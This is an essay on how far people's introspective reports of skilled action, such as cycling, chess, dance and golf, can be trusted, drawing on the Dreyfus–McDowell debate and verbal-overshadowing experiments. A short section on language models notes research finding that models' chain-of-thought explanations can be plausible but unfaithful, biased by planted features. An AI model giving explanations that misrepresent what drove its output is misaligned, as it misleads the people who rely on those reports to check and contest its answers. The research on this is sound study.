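# Introspective reports of skilled action and the trustworthiness of self-explanations

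## What it means for a report to be faithful to a skill

An introspective report of skilled action is a person's account of doing something they are good at, covering what they noticed, what they responded to, and why they did one thing rather than another. Coaches and teachers rely on such accounts, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much to trust them. More recently, researchers have asked a similar question about the explanations that language models generate for their own output.

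A cyclist who is asked why she turned the handlebar in a bend will probably answer that she wanted to stay on the road. That is true, and it explains why she turned at all, but not why she began to turn when she did or why she turned the bar by that angle and not a slightly larger one. Her reason is coarse, and every rider who gets round the bend shares it. The timing and angle depend on finer details, such as her speed, the curvature of the road ahead and her distance from its edge.

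Vansteenkiste, Van Hamme and colleagues (2014), in *Cycling around a Curve*, measured some of these. They asked 25 students to cycle along a curved lane, 1.5 metres wide, in a gymnasium at about 8, 14 and 19 km/h, keeping to the centre. An eye tracker recorded where the riders looked (17 of the recordings were good enough to use). As speed rose, gaze shifted from the centre of the lane, where the rider was about to go, towards the inside edge, which is a good guide to how sharply a lane curves. Riders also entered the bend farther from the inside edge, at about 100 cm at the highest speed compared with 91 cm at the lowest, although the centre of the lane was at 72.5 cm. A rider would probably not mention either change without being asked.

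Researchers have had trouble finding these things out even with instruments. For nearly 20 years, the leading candidate for where car drivers look in a bend was the "tangent point", the innermost point of the bend as the driver sees it. But in *Pursuit Eye-Movements in Curve Driving*, Lappi, Pekkanen and Itkonen (2013) wrote that nobody had yet established whether drivers look at that point or at some other part of the road, and they studied eye movements recorded in real driving to find out.

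### Skills, considerations and reports

In *Skill*, Pavese (2026) defines a skill as an acquired ability to do a task intentionally. Instincts and inborn talents don't qualify because they are not acquired. Habits are acquired, but drilling alone can produce them. To show what "intentionally" requires, Pavese describes a basketball player who catches every pass by quick reflex, without thinking. If the player can still adjust the movement to their goals and to what they see, the catch is intentional and exercises a skill. If they would catch the ball even when doing so defeated their goals, the catch is at most evidence of a skill.

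So a skilled act can be intentional even if the agent doesn't reflect while doing it. But the agent may still have nothing to report afterwards. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called such fluent activity "absorbed coping", argued that it leaves the agent with no reasons to report.

A *consideration* is a feature of the situation that the agent responds to and that affects what the agent does. The agent need not think about it. The curvature of a lane, for example, is a consideration in a cyclist's steering even if it never crosses her mind. If she sees wet leaves and worries about them but rides over them exactly as if they were dry, they are not a consideration in her steering.

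Introspection, as philosophers now use the word, is a way of learning only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives these as minimum conditions, and philosophers disagree about what more to require. An introspective report puts the result into words. A *self-explanation* is an agent's own account, in words, of why it did something, so it also makes a claim about causes. That claim can be wrong even if a rider accurately reports what went through her mind in the bend, because she may be mistaken about whether it moved her hands.

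### Plausible and faithful

A self-explanation is *faithful* if it matches the factors that produced the behaviour. It is *plausible* if it sounds right to a listener, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction comes from research on explaining what language-processing software does, but it applies just as well to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that their colleagues kept conflating the two.

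To turn a bicycle left, for example, a rider normally first turns the handlebar slightly to the right. The wheels move out to the right from under her, the bicycle leans left, and then the bar turns to the left. All this happens quickly, and most riders never notice the first turn to the right. Wilbur Wright, the aviation pioneer, asked dozens of cyclists how they turned left, and none got all the facts right at the first attempt. Almost all said they turned the bar to the left. When he pressed them, some agreed that they first turned it a little to the right, though a few may just have been agreeing with him.

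Here are four answers a rider might give to Wright's question:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "I leaned to the left." | "I just turned the handlebar to the left." |
| Odd | "I turned the handlebar to the right first." | "I rang the bell, and that brought me round." |

A listener who knew nothing of how bicycles work would accept the top row and reject the bottom one, and would be wrong about half the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of how good it seems, because that judgement measures plausibility. Anyone who understood the system well enough to judge the explanation's faithfulness would not have needed it. They worry most about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation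 for the program's actual reasoning.

A report can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights parts of a text as the "reasons" for its answer, picking random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would go with correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the program decided.

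Faithfulness also does not require that the act was a good one. A cyclist who swerved because she mistook a shadow for a pothole gives a faithful explanation if she says that this is why she swerved.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. An explanation might be reliable for some tasks or ranges of cases but not others. In the gymnasium study, for example, "I look where I'm going" would have described riders fairly well at 8 km/h but less well when the same riders were going 19 km/h.

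### Three ways a report can fail

People may be unable to report the information that controls a skilled act. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, observed that he could ride a bicycle while having no idea, or an entirely wrong one, of how he kept his balance. Psychologists distinguish procedural knowledge, which people show by doing, from declarative knowledge, which they can state. Polanyi also cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, whose subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch that the experimenters could detect only by amplifying the muscle's electrical signal a million times. The subjects could not feel the twitch, so they could not have reported it, however honest they were or however good their memory.

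In other cases, people can learn to notice what they respond to. In a study by Lazarus and McCleary, which Polanyi also cites, people briefly saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. But Polanyi notes that once someone has identified the details at work in experiments like this one, people can readily observe them. So when someone can't say what she responds to, she may be unable to notice it, or it may only be that nobody has pointed it out yet.

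A report can also fail because giving it changes the activity, which researchers call *reactivity*. Polanyi held that attending to the separate elements of a skill impairs the whole, as when a batsman misses the stroke because he looks at his bat instead of the ball. He thought total attention to the elements would paralyse the performance altogether. He supported this with everyday examples, not measurements of performers. The French philosopher Auguste Comte had already objected in 1830 that a thinker cannot divide in two, with one half reasoning while the other looks on. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James agreed that a feeling must be past before anyone can name it, and held that saying "I am angry" takes some of the force out of the anger. He compared catching a thought in transit to grabbing a spinning top to catch its motion.

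Finally, the speaker may build the report afterwards from general beliefs about why people do things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people usually explain their responses this way. According to Von Eckhardt's summary in *Introspection, psychology of* (2017), they held that such people consult an implicit common-sense theory and do not introspect at all. A report is called *confabulation* when it is sincere but false and the speaker produced it without access to the real cause. A report built from general beliefs can still be true. For example, a cyclist who can't remember braking may correctly infer that she slowed for the wet road, because that is what cyclists do.

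One report can fail in more than one of these ways. Wright's cyclists had probably never noticed the small turn to the right, and so filled the gap in their reports with the belief that things go where one points them.

### During, just after, long after

The timing of a report affects which of these failures is likely. A report given during the act draws on what is happening at that moment, but giving it takes attention away from the act. John Stuart Mill answered Comte by proposing that we study a mental act through memory, the moment after it happens, when the impression is still fresh and observing the act can no longer disturb it.

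Waiting until after the action to ask for a report reduces reactivity but leaves more room for reconstruction. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, pointed out that retrospection can recover only what memory has kept, and that association may add material that was never part of the original process. A person who knows that a question is coming may also start observing too early. To avoid this, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt had people carry beepers that went off at long, unpredictable intervals, and asked them what had been in their minds just before the beep.

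Reports given straight after the act can be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1978 experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, who showed people pairs of letters and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order. When people reported simply knowing the answer, they had responded quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they reported running through the alphabet from one letter towards the other, their response times rose with the length of the run they described. The response times therefore supported the reports. However, reciting letters is easier to report accurately than steering a bicycle, because it already involves words.

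An account given long after the act, over dinner or in a memoir, is not introspection in the philosophers' sense, because the speaker has only memory and general beliefs to draw on. The speaker may also be unable to tell which of the two a given detail came from.

### The counterfactual test

The basic check on any report is the *counterfactual test*, which means changing one feature of the situation, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the cyclist says she braked because of a parked van. If she rides the bend again without the van and brakes just as hard at the same spot, the van probably wasn't a consideration, however sincere she was. The test can also reveal considerations she left out or would deny.

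Nisbett and Bellows ran a test of this kind in 1977. Participants read about a supposed job applicant and then judged the person, and only some of them were told that they would later meet the applicant. Participants denied that this news had affected how flexible they thought the applicant was, but comparing the two groups showed a large effect. They also believed that reading about the applicant knocking over a cup of coffee had changed how sympathetic the person seemed, but it had not. Because the comparison is between groups, it shows that the news influenced participants on the whole, but not that any particular participant who denied its influence was wrong.

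For software, the usual version is *erasure*. The experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as most important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the least important ones and expects it to stay the same. But one feature can substitute for another. If a lane has both a painted line and a kerb, a rider who was following the line may steer just as well by the kerb once the line is gone, even though her report that she followed the line was true. Erasure works best when each feature contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than no change, but even a change is hard to interpret if the altered situation is so strange that the agent treats it as a different task.

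### Language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. With further training it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, text that comes before the answer and often reads like a person working through the problem. People ask models for reasons so that they can decide whether to rely on an answer, find mistakes and contest decisions. A reply in ordinary language is also the easiest kind of explanation to get. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that methods for scoring the influence of each input word require a great deal of computation with the largest models, and that studying a model's internal mechanisms takes advanced expertise.

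Models' self-explanations have been called highly plausible and "questionably faithful". Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers use indirect tests, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary by task or model. Some results are discouraging. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) cites work in which experimenters planted features that biased a model's chain of thought. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations help others predict what the models will do.

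The counterfactual test is in one respect easier to run on a model than on a person. An experimenter can repeat a question a thousand times with one word changed, and the answers won't be affected by fatigue or by memory of earlier versions, which could reveal to a person what the experiment is testing. But Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may answer the same question differently each time, and that deleting a comma can change its answer. One changed answer therefore proves little, and the experimenter has to compare how often the answer changes when the cited feature is removed with how often it changes when something irrelevant is removed.

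## The argument that absorbed skill leaves no reasons to report

A cyclist may be unable to say what guided her hands through a bend, even if she is asked immediately afterward, has a good memory and has no wish to deceive. Hubert Dreyfus thought this was normal for experts. He thought that asking sooner or more carefully would not help, because someone absorbed in a skilled act is not acting on reasons.

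Dreyfus developed this view in a dispute with the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that concepts shape everything adult human beings experience and do. The dispute began when Dreyfus (2006), in *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, asked whether philosophers can describe the "conceptual upper floors" of knowledge while ignoring the bodily skill on the ground floor. They exchanged replies in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007, and both then wrote chapters for a volume on the dispute that Joseph Schear edited in 2013.

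Pieced together from these writings, Dreyfus's argument runs:

1. Beginners follow rules. As they become expert, trained responsiveness to whole situations replaces the rules.
2. An expert who is fully absorbed in acting feels drawn towards some movements and away from others. She does not experience separate objects that she could think about.
3. Reflecting on the act turns these pulls and pushes into objects of thought, and so changes them.
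4. Therefore, any reasons she gives afterwards are reconstructions, and they do not describe what guided her.

### How experts leave the rules behind

Dreyfus worked out his account of expertise with his brother Stuart, an operations researcher. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) divides learning a skill into stages, using examples from chess, flying and foreign languages. Stuart later revised the stages with the philosopher B. Scot Rousse. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) follows a driver and other learners through them.

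A novice driver applies rules, such as a formula for the safe following distance at each speed, to things that anyone could recognise without experience of driving. An advanced beginner also notices things that only experience teaches, such as the way a nearby driver's head tilts when he is texting. There is now too much to attend to, so a competent driver chooses a goal, which settles what matters. Coming off a motorway, she considers her speed, the road surface and the cars in front and behind, concludes that she is going too fast, and works out how to slow down. A proficient driver feels in the seat of his pants that he is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it. When an expert has the same feeling, his foot comes off the accelerator without any decision. People who keep experimenting with alternatives to what already works can go beyond expertise to mastery.

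The Dreyfus brothers denied that experts still apply the old rules, only faster or without noticing. Foultier stresses this point in *Letting the Body Find Its Way*, an essay on bodily awareness in dance: the rules experts fall back on when something goes wrong may not be the ones that guide successful action. If so, an expert who answers "why did you do that?" with the rule her instructor taught her gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Rousse and Dreyfus cite an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, far more than anyone could learn rules for.

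Dreyfus and Dreyfus stated this premise more confidently than their evidence warranted. They conceded that no argument in principle shows that the brain doesn't store abstract rules, and relied on the lack of experimental evidence that it does. This makes little difference to the question of reports, because even if a driver's brain applies such rules, she cannot use them to explain what she did unless she can consult them.

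### Pulls and pushes

In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) describes absorbed action with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. When Sartre runs after a streetcar, he is aware of the streetcar as something to catch, but not of himself running. The "I" appears only when he thinks about the episode later. Dreyfus goes further and holds that in full absorption even awareness of the objects disappears. Someone leaving a room doesn't see the doorknob as a doorknob, but her hand takes its shape as she reaches for it. He distinguishes what a thing allows from the pull it exerts. A door allows people to go out whether or not anybody wants to, but the pull on the hand exists only for someone on the way out.

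Blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, was one of Dreyfus's main examples because it seems to leave no time for thought. Dreyfus had once heard a grandmaster say that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he could take in the position. If that description is accurate, a grandmaster who is asked about such a move can only look at the board and work out what was good about the move, as a spectator would.

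Schear's own chapter explains why this should leave nothing to report. To judge or to act for a reason, a person needs something definite to think about, such as spring in the judgement that spring has begun. According to Schear, a field of pulls and pushes has no parts that the agent could hold on to and recognise again, so she cannot grasp it in thought even afterwards.

This would rule out introspection as a source of the explanation. But a reconstruction can still be true, for example if a cyclist learns from an eye tracker where she was looking. Dreyfus's conclusion is therefore too strong if "reconstruction" is meant to imply "false".

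### Chuck Knoblauch's throws

Dreyfus's best-known example of reflection spoiling a skill is the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who won a fielding award as the Minnesota Twins' second baseman in 1997. When he moved to the New York Yankees the following year, he had the highest fielding average of any second baseman in history, according to Caola's biographical essay *Chuck Knoblauch*. Then he began to miss the short throw to first base, one of the simplest in the game. His errors rose from an average of eight a year between 1992 and 1997 to 18 a year in his first three seasons in New York. On 15 June 2000 he made three bad throws in one game, and by 2001 the Yankees had moved him to left field.

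Dreyfus thought that Knoblauch had started thinking about his throwing. McDowell suggested more specifically that Knoblauch was trying to perform the small movements of a throw deliberately, instead of simply throwing the ball. Dreyfus accepted in 2007 that this could explain such a dramatic collapse. But he still held that ordinary self-monitoring is harmful too, and that even noticing that things are going well is enough to break the flow. In *The return of the myth of the mental*, from the same year, he wrote that monitoring reduces an expert to competence at best.

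The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, points out that Knoblauch never said he was thinking about his throws. Caola blames performance anxiety. Anxiety may have made Knoblauch attend to his arm or spoiled his throws in some other way, and each bad throw gave him more to be anxious about. The trouble also came and went. He made only two throwing errors in his last 77 games of 1998. Nobody recorded what he was attending to in good spells or bad ones, so we can't tell from his case which explanation is right. Experiments in which golfers attend to their own strokes are a better test.

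Even if Dreyfus was right about Knoblauch, the example would show only that players throw worse when they think about the throw while making it. A player who threw well without thinking might still be able to say, a minute later, what he had responded to.

### Natorp's objection and Heidegger's reply

Dreyfus can rule that out only if reflection distorts an experience even when it comes too late to disturb the act. The German philosopher Paul Natorp argued something like this in 1912 against phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, reports two parts to Natorp's objection. The first is that reflecting on an experience turns it into an object to look at, whereas the person had been living through it. The second is that describing an experience requires general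 words, which group it with other experiences and lose what was particular to it. "I braked", for instance, covers both a touch on the lever and an emergency stop.

In lectures around 1920, Martin Heidegger replied to Natorp that people already roughly understand what they live through and express this understanding spontaneously. He argued that they don't force descriptions onto their lives from outside, and that philosophical description continues this everyday expression. A cyclist who mutters "too fast" halfway round a bend puts her experience into words as part of riding.

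Heidegger's reply is a good answer to the charge that words are always foreign to experience. It helps less in judging whether a particular description is right, because the mutter could be mistaken, and it doesn't address the things that riders respond to without experiencing them. Zahavi takes a middle position, which he finds in most of the phenomenologists. They accepted that reflection alters an experience, but thought it does so by bringing out what was already there implicitly, with some loss as well as gain.

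Natorp's point about general words also proves less than it seems to. "The van was red" can be true even though it leaves out the exact shade. Likewise, a report of a skilled act can leave out details and still be accurate about what it includes.

### McDowell's answer

McDowell agrees with Dreyfus that experts often act without attending to what they are doing, but denies that their concepts therefore play no part. He counts an experience as conceptual if the person can use it in judgement and reasoning, whether or not she does so at the time. Someone who sees a shade of colour she has no name for can still remember it and reason about it. Dreyfus at first took him to mean that experts apply general concepts, and that the mind stands back from the body and directs it. McDowell rejected both readings, and Dreyfus withdrew them. McDowell holds that concepts can be as specific as the situation,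 and that the mind is already at work in the moving body.

McDowell makes the same claim about action. Kant held that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts, and McDowell adapts this by saying that action always involves an "I do", even when the agent isn't watching herself. So he says that Knoblauch, in his good years, understood perfectly well that he was throwing to first base to put the runner out. Likewise, a chess master absorbed in a fast game is aware of what he is doing and can give his reasons for a move afterwards.

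Dreyfus objected that this treats an ability as if it were always in use. People exercise their abilities only on some occasions, and "capacities can't pervade anything". A player can step back and think about his throwing, but it doesn't follow that this ability plays any part when he is simply throwing. Dreyfus added that if people were always monitoring themselves implicitly, attending to what they do would not make them worse at it. McDowell could fairly answer that knowing what one is doing is different from monitoring it. A cyclist can tell a passer-by that she is on her way home without having monitored anything.

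But such an answer may not explain her movements. A reviewer of Schear's volume for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that experts can state "banal facts" of this kind and can often give a more detailed analysis. The banal facts are true, but they don't explain why a player made a particular movement at a particular moment. "I was trying to get him out" explains why Knoblauch threw to first base, but not when he let go of the ball, and letting go at the wrong moment would have been enough to ruin the throw. The detailed analysis might explain the timing, but if Dreyfus is right, the player has made up that analysis afterwards from other materials. The reviewer thinks McDowell asserts the contrary without dealing with this problem.

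The rejoinder works better for baseball than for chess. A chess move is the same move however the hand carries it out, so "I moved the knight to attack the king and the rook together" leaves no finer detail to ask about. In chess the doubt is whether the stated reason produced the move. Any strong player can find a good reason for a good move, even one she has never seen before, and a master can do this for his own moves. His explanation will then sound right whether or not the reason was on his mind, or influenced him in any way, when he moved.

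Joseph Rouse, another contributor to Schear's volume, tries to reconcile the two sides by separating these issues. He says McDowell is concerned with norms and Dreyfus with description. We can ask whether a chess move was justified, since anyone who could not be held to the standards of chess would not be playing chess. Whether the player applied any concepts in choosing the move is a further question. On this reading, the master's defense of his knight move may be a good justification but a false account of what caused it.

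The reviewer replies that Rouse has misunderstood Dreyfus, who accepts that experts evaluate their performance when something goes wrong but denies that this evaluation can capture the fine sensitivities that make the performance succeed. That is a fair account of Dreyfus, but Rouse's distinction is still useful to anyone who asks an expert for reasons. A student who wants to know whether a master's move was sound needs the justification, whether or not he thought of it at the board, but if she wants to learn to see what he sees, she needs the causes of the move.

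### Awareness without reflection

Zahavi thinks that Dreyfus and McDowell make the same mistake. Both link having a mind to concepts and reasons, and they disagree only about whether absorbed action involves mind in this sense. Zahavi argues that people are aware of what they are doing in a way that requires neither concepts nor self-observation. For someone looking at a portrait, seeing it feels different from remembering or imagining it, and she is aware of the difference without observing herself or thinking about the fact that she is looking.

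Dreyfus sometimes wrote as though absorbed action involved no such awareness. He compared it to flying along an airport radio beam, where a signal sounds only if the plane strays off course. While the pilot is on the beam, "there is no experience at all". He also likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. Zahavi asks how there could be a phenomenology of something that nobody experiences. Elsewhere, Dreyfus wrote that experts feel the situation drawing movements out of them, which is an experience. He also conceded that Heidegger, on whom he relied heavily, may side with McDowell on whether everyday activity includes some awareness of oneself.

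If Zahavi is right, an expert has some awareness to draw on when she describes what she was doing and what it was like. But Zahavi himself says that this awareness is not knowledge, only something such knowledge requires. It also has little to do with causes. A rider may have been aware of leaning and of the wind on her face but completely unaware of what set the angle of her handlebar. Zahavi's argument therefore supports her introspective reports but leaves her self-explanations as doubtful as before.

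Taylor Carman, in the same volume as Zahavi, gives the example of conversation. People in conversation know what they are talking about, but they also respond to tempo, mood and whose turn it is to speak, and they would find it hard to say how. So an agent can have plenty of thinkable objects in view and still be guided by things she can't put into words. Part of Dreyfus's conclusion could therefore be true even if total absorption never happens.

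### Dancers, chess players and a string quartet

Montero rejects the account of expert action that most of the others assume. In her chapter for Schear's volume, she describes deliberating on stage about how to respond to the music, and dancers who whisper instructions to themselves, such as "stretch-lift-whoosh", to stay focused. She reports that dancing on autopilot bores the dancer and produces a performance without spark. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2016 book, *Thought in Action*, she holds that experts performing at or near their best frequently plan, deliberate and monitor their movements, and that this doesn't generally interfere with their performance. She counts as experts people who have practised almost daily for ten or more years and are still trying to improve. She allows that everyday skills such as tying knots or changing gear may be automatic,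 whereas Rousse and Dreyfus apply their stages to both everyday and elite skills.

In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2018), Montero argued that chess players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game, the example that should have suited Dreyfus best. In a game of 40 moves, that is an average of a second and a half per move. She drew on two small studies of chess players, what players told her, and theoretical arguments about which skills are automatic. She was also arguing against McDowell, who had agreed with Dreyfus that players in such games don't deliberate.

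Stuart Dreyfus drew the opposite conclusion from fast chess. He argued in 1982 that strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so calculating ahead can't be crucial to their play (recalled in Dreyfus and Rousse's 2018 commentary on the psychologist Fernand Gobet). But ten seconds is enough for some calculation, and even if masters can play well without calculating, they may still calculate when they have the chance.

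Gobet had objected that chess experts search through possible moves a great deal when they need to, as research going back to the 1940s had found. Dreyfus and Rousse call this an attack on a caricature, and Rousse and Dreyfus later said the same of Montero. They say their claim was always about what experts do "when things are proceeding normally". An expert who meets an unfamiliar situation falls back on deliberation, as a practised walker does when he keeps tripping over tree roots in a strange park and tells himself to lift his feet. An expert may also deliberate to improve on a first intuition. The brothers' 1986 book does discuss this, so the complaint against Gobet is reasonable. But Foultier finds that Hubert's later papers, the ones McDowell was answering, made the cruder claim that deliberation undermines the flow.

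The qualification doesn't remove the conflict with Montero, because she too is talking about performances that are going well. It also makes the claim harder to test. Rousse and Dreyfus count a situation as sufficiently familiar if the expert has an intuitive sense of it. If the only sign of this sense is that the expert acted without deliberating, then whenever an expert deliberates, the situation will count as not familiar enough, and no observation could count against the claim.

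Montero's own evidence has limits. One reviewer of *Thought in Action* found it "sometimes anecdotal", though often telling, and Times Higher Education's review complained that she relied mostly on anecdote and assertion. She is also selective about which performers she believes. The ballerina Violette Verdy said that she "wasn't even there" during one great performance. Montero suggests that the performance may really have been mindful, and that Verdy's report was an interpretation of it. Foultier objects that this explains the experience away. Dreyfus does the same with experts who say they were thinking, so both he and Montero accept the reports that fit their views and reinterpret the others.

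A dancer who whispers "stretch-lift-whoosh" can report it accurately because it was already in words. The whisper may well have affected how she moved, but it doesn't determine how fast her leg rises, just as "stay on the road" doesn't determine the angle of a handlebar. The reviewer of Schear's volume observes that conscious thought may contribute directly to elite performance even though much of the performer's experience is hard to put into concepts.

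The philosopher Simon Høffding interviewed the members of the Danish String Quartet about what it is like for them to play. They described several different states, including playing while their minds wandered and an absorption so deep that they struggled to describe it. The same reviewer cites his work, with another study of musicians, as evidence that performers' experience is much more complex than Dreyfus supposed. If one violinist can play well in several of these states, then there is no single way that expert action feels, and an expert's ability to give reasons may vary within one concert. These musicians too gave their descriptions after playing, so Dreyfus could have discounted them.

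### How could Dreyfus know?

Dreyfus's own evidence was of much the same kind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1980 that their method was to analyse and systematise performers' reports of how their perception changes as they learn. They drew on the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz, research into how chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. The pilots said that as they became experts, they stopped being aware of flying an aeroplane and simply felt that they were flying. The story of the grandmaster's arm and Sartre's description of running for the streetcar are also performers' reports.

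Zahavi presses this point with an argument from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Anyone who says that reflection falsifies experience must have compared the two, which requires some access to the experience other than reflection. It is hard to see what that could be. Dreyfus can't rely on his own reflection, since he thinks it distorts, or on interviews, since he regards the answers as rationalisations. He could infer what goes on in experts from their behaviour, but Zahavi doubts that this would still count as phenomenology.

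Dreyfus could reply with Sartre's claim, which he mentions with approval, that an absorbed experience leaves a trace of itself as it was before reflection. If it does, he can use the trace to say what absorption was like. But then other experts can use it too, and some of their reports will be accurate.

A more modest position would be to trust experts about what they experienced but not about what caused their actions. A pilot might be right that no rules went through his mind and wrong about why he banked when he did. This position is consistent and fits most of Dreyfus's examples. To adopt it, Dreyfus would have to give up the claim that reflection always distorts experience. He would still have to be cautious about reports that a thought did not occur, because a player who remembers no deliberation may have deliberated for half a second and forgotten it.

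Rousse and Dreyfus's discussion of Wagner Dodge shows how easily people fall into reconstruction. Dodge was the foreman of a firefighting crew in Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949. As a wildfire closed in, he saved his life by setting fire to the grass around him and lying down in the ashes. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that he had already sensed, in a vague tension, that the tall grass might matter. He may have, but they are explaining another man's split-second decision seventy years later, and they chose an explanation that fits their theory.

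The Dreyfus brothers supported their preference for descriptions over laboratory results by citing research on judges who set bail and passed sentence. The judges followed the published guidelines in the laboratory, but in court, when they did not know they were being studied, they relied heavily on the recommendations of lawyers and probation officers. An artificial experiment can therefore produce misleading results about a skill. However, the researchers discovered this by watching the judges at work, and a judge asked for his reasons might well have recited the guidelines.

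### What experiments could settle

Experiments can provide evidence about whether trained responsiveness replaces rules, because the question is about how people perform. A researcher could give chess players a task that occupies their verbal thinking and see whether the experts' play suffers less than the beginners'.

Whether absorbed experts have anything to think about depends partly on how we define a thinkable object. If it is anything a person could single out as "that", nearly everything an expert experiences qualifies, and McDowell is right without needing any evidence about experts. If it has to be something the expert noticed while acting, Dreyfus may be right about some skills and wrong about others. Researchers could find out by interrupting performers at unpredictable moments, as Hurlburt did with his beepers, although an interruption might itself bring objects to mind.

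The idea that reflection changes a skilled act combines two claims. The first, that a description selects and generalises, follows from what words are and needs no experiment. The second, that attending to a movement makes it worse, is about performance and could be true of a beginner's golf stroke but false of a dancer's leap.

Dreyfus's conclusion that experts' stated reasons don't match what guided them can also be tested without relying on the expert's introspection. A counterfactual test can establish what a cyclist responds to in a bend, and the experimenter can compare the result with what she says. The test result is the second source of information that Husserl thought the sceptic lacked. The comparison would show whether her explanation was faithful, but not whether she had experienced the bend as an object or as a pull on her hands.

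## Whether describing a skill changes it

Dreyfus used examples such as Chuck Knoblauch's throws to support his premise that reflection transforms absorbed coping. Psychologists have measured how reflection affects performance, usually by comparing people asked to put a skill or a memory into words with people who did something else. Some experimenters asked for a description afterwards. Others asked people to attend to their own movements while making them, or to say aloud whatever they were thinking. These requests have different effects, so whether reflection spoils a skill depends on the kind of reflection.

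### Describing a bank robber

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1990. People watched a video of a staged bank robbery and then spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task. For the next five minutes, half wrote a description of the robber and the other half listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) reports that 64% of those who had not described him chose correctly, compared with 38% of those who had. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this *verbal overshadowing*, a term that now covers the impairment of any memory or skill after someone has described it in words.

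Schooler proposed two explanations. The first is that describing a face leaves an inexact verbal record of it, which interferes with the visual memory when the person looks at the line-up. The second is that describing makes people go through a face feature by feature, while recognising a face depends on taking it in as a whole. If the first is right, a poor description should do more harm than a good one, whereas if the second is right, even a perfect description could do harm.

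The size of the effect was uncertain for years. A 2001 meta-analysis estimated it at about 12 percentage points. But the published studies included more statistically significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. To settle the question, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and line-up (*Registered replication report*). Their protocol mistakenly reversed the two middle tasks, so people described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. After one laboratory noticed the error, 22 of them ran a second experiment with the tasks in the original order.

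In the original order, describing the robber lowered the chance of picking him by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found a drop. With the order reversed, describing him lowered it by only 4 points (1 to 7). No single laboratory found clear evidence of this smaller effect, which appeared only when the researchers combined the results from all 31.

Reversing the tasks changed both how long people waited before describing the robber and how long they then waited before seeing the line-up. The effect may therefore wear off within 20 minutes, or it may arise only when people describe a memory that is no longer fresh. The difference matters to police because witnesses often give a description some time after a crime but seldom just before a line-up.

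Describing the robber may have made people more cautious rather than worsened their memory of his face. When the describers failed to pick him, they were more likely than the others to say that he wasn't there, and less likely to pick an innocent person. He was in every line-up, so the experiment couldn't separate caution from forgetting. Either would count as reactivity, since describing the robber changed what people did next, but only forgetting would support Schooler's explanations.

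Overshadowing seems to depend on how far people's ability to perceive something exceeds their ability to describe it. In Melcher and Schooler's 1996 experiment, describing a wine made amateur wine drinkers worse at recognising it later. It had no significant effect on novices, who had little of either ability, or on connoisseurs, who had both. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues found a similar pattern with 92 people who watched short videos of fencing and then tried to pick out the sequence they had seen from four alternatives. Describing the sequence before choosing raised novices' success from 70% to 90% but lowered recreational fencers' success from 93% to 81%. Experts scored 96% or 97% either way, so the test may have been too easy to reveal any harm to them. The experiment also tested only how well people recognised other people's fencing, which is a different skill from fencing.

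### Five minutes between putts

In a 2008 experiment with 80 golfers, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson tested whether describing a movement makes people worse at performing it. According to *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012), the better 40 had played for almost nine years and averaged 42.5 strokes over nine holes, while the other 40 had played for about six years and averaged 54.6. Each golfer putted at a hole 183 cm away until three balls in a row went in. They then spent five minutes either describing what they remembered of their putting or doing an unrelated verbal task, and putted again until they had holed three in a row. The better golfers who had described their putting needed about twice as many putts as those who had not, but describing made no significant difference among the weaker golfers.

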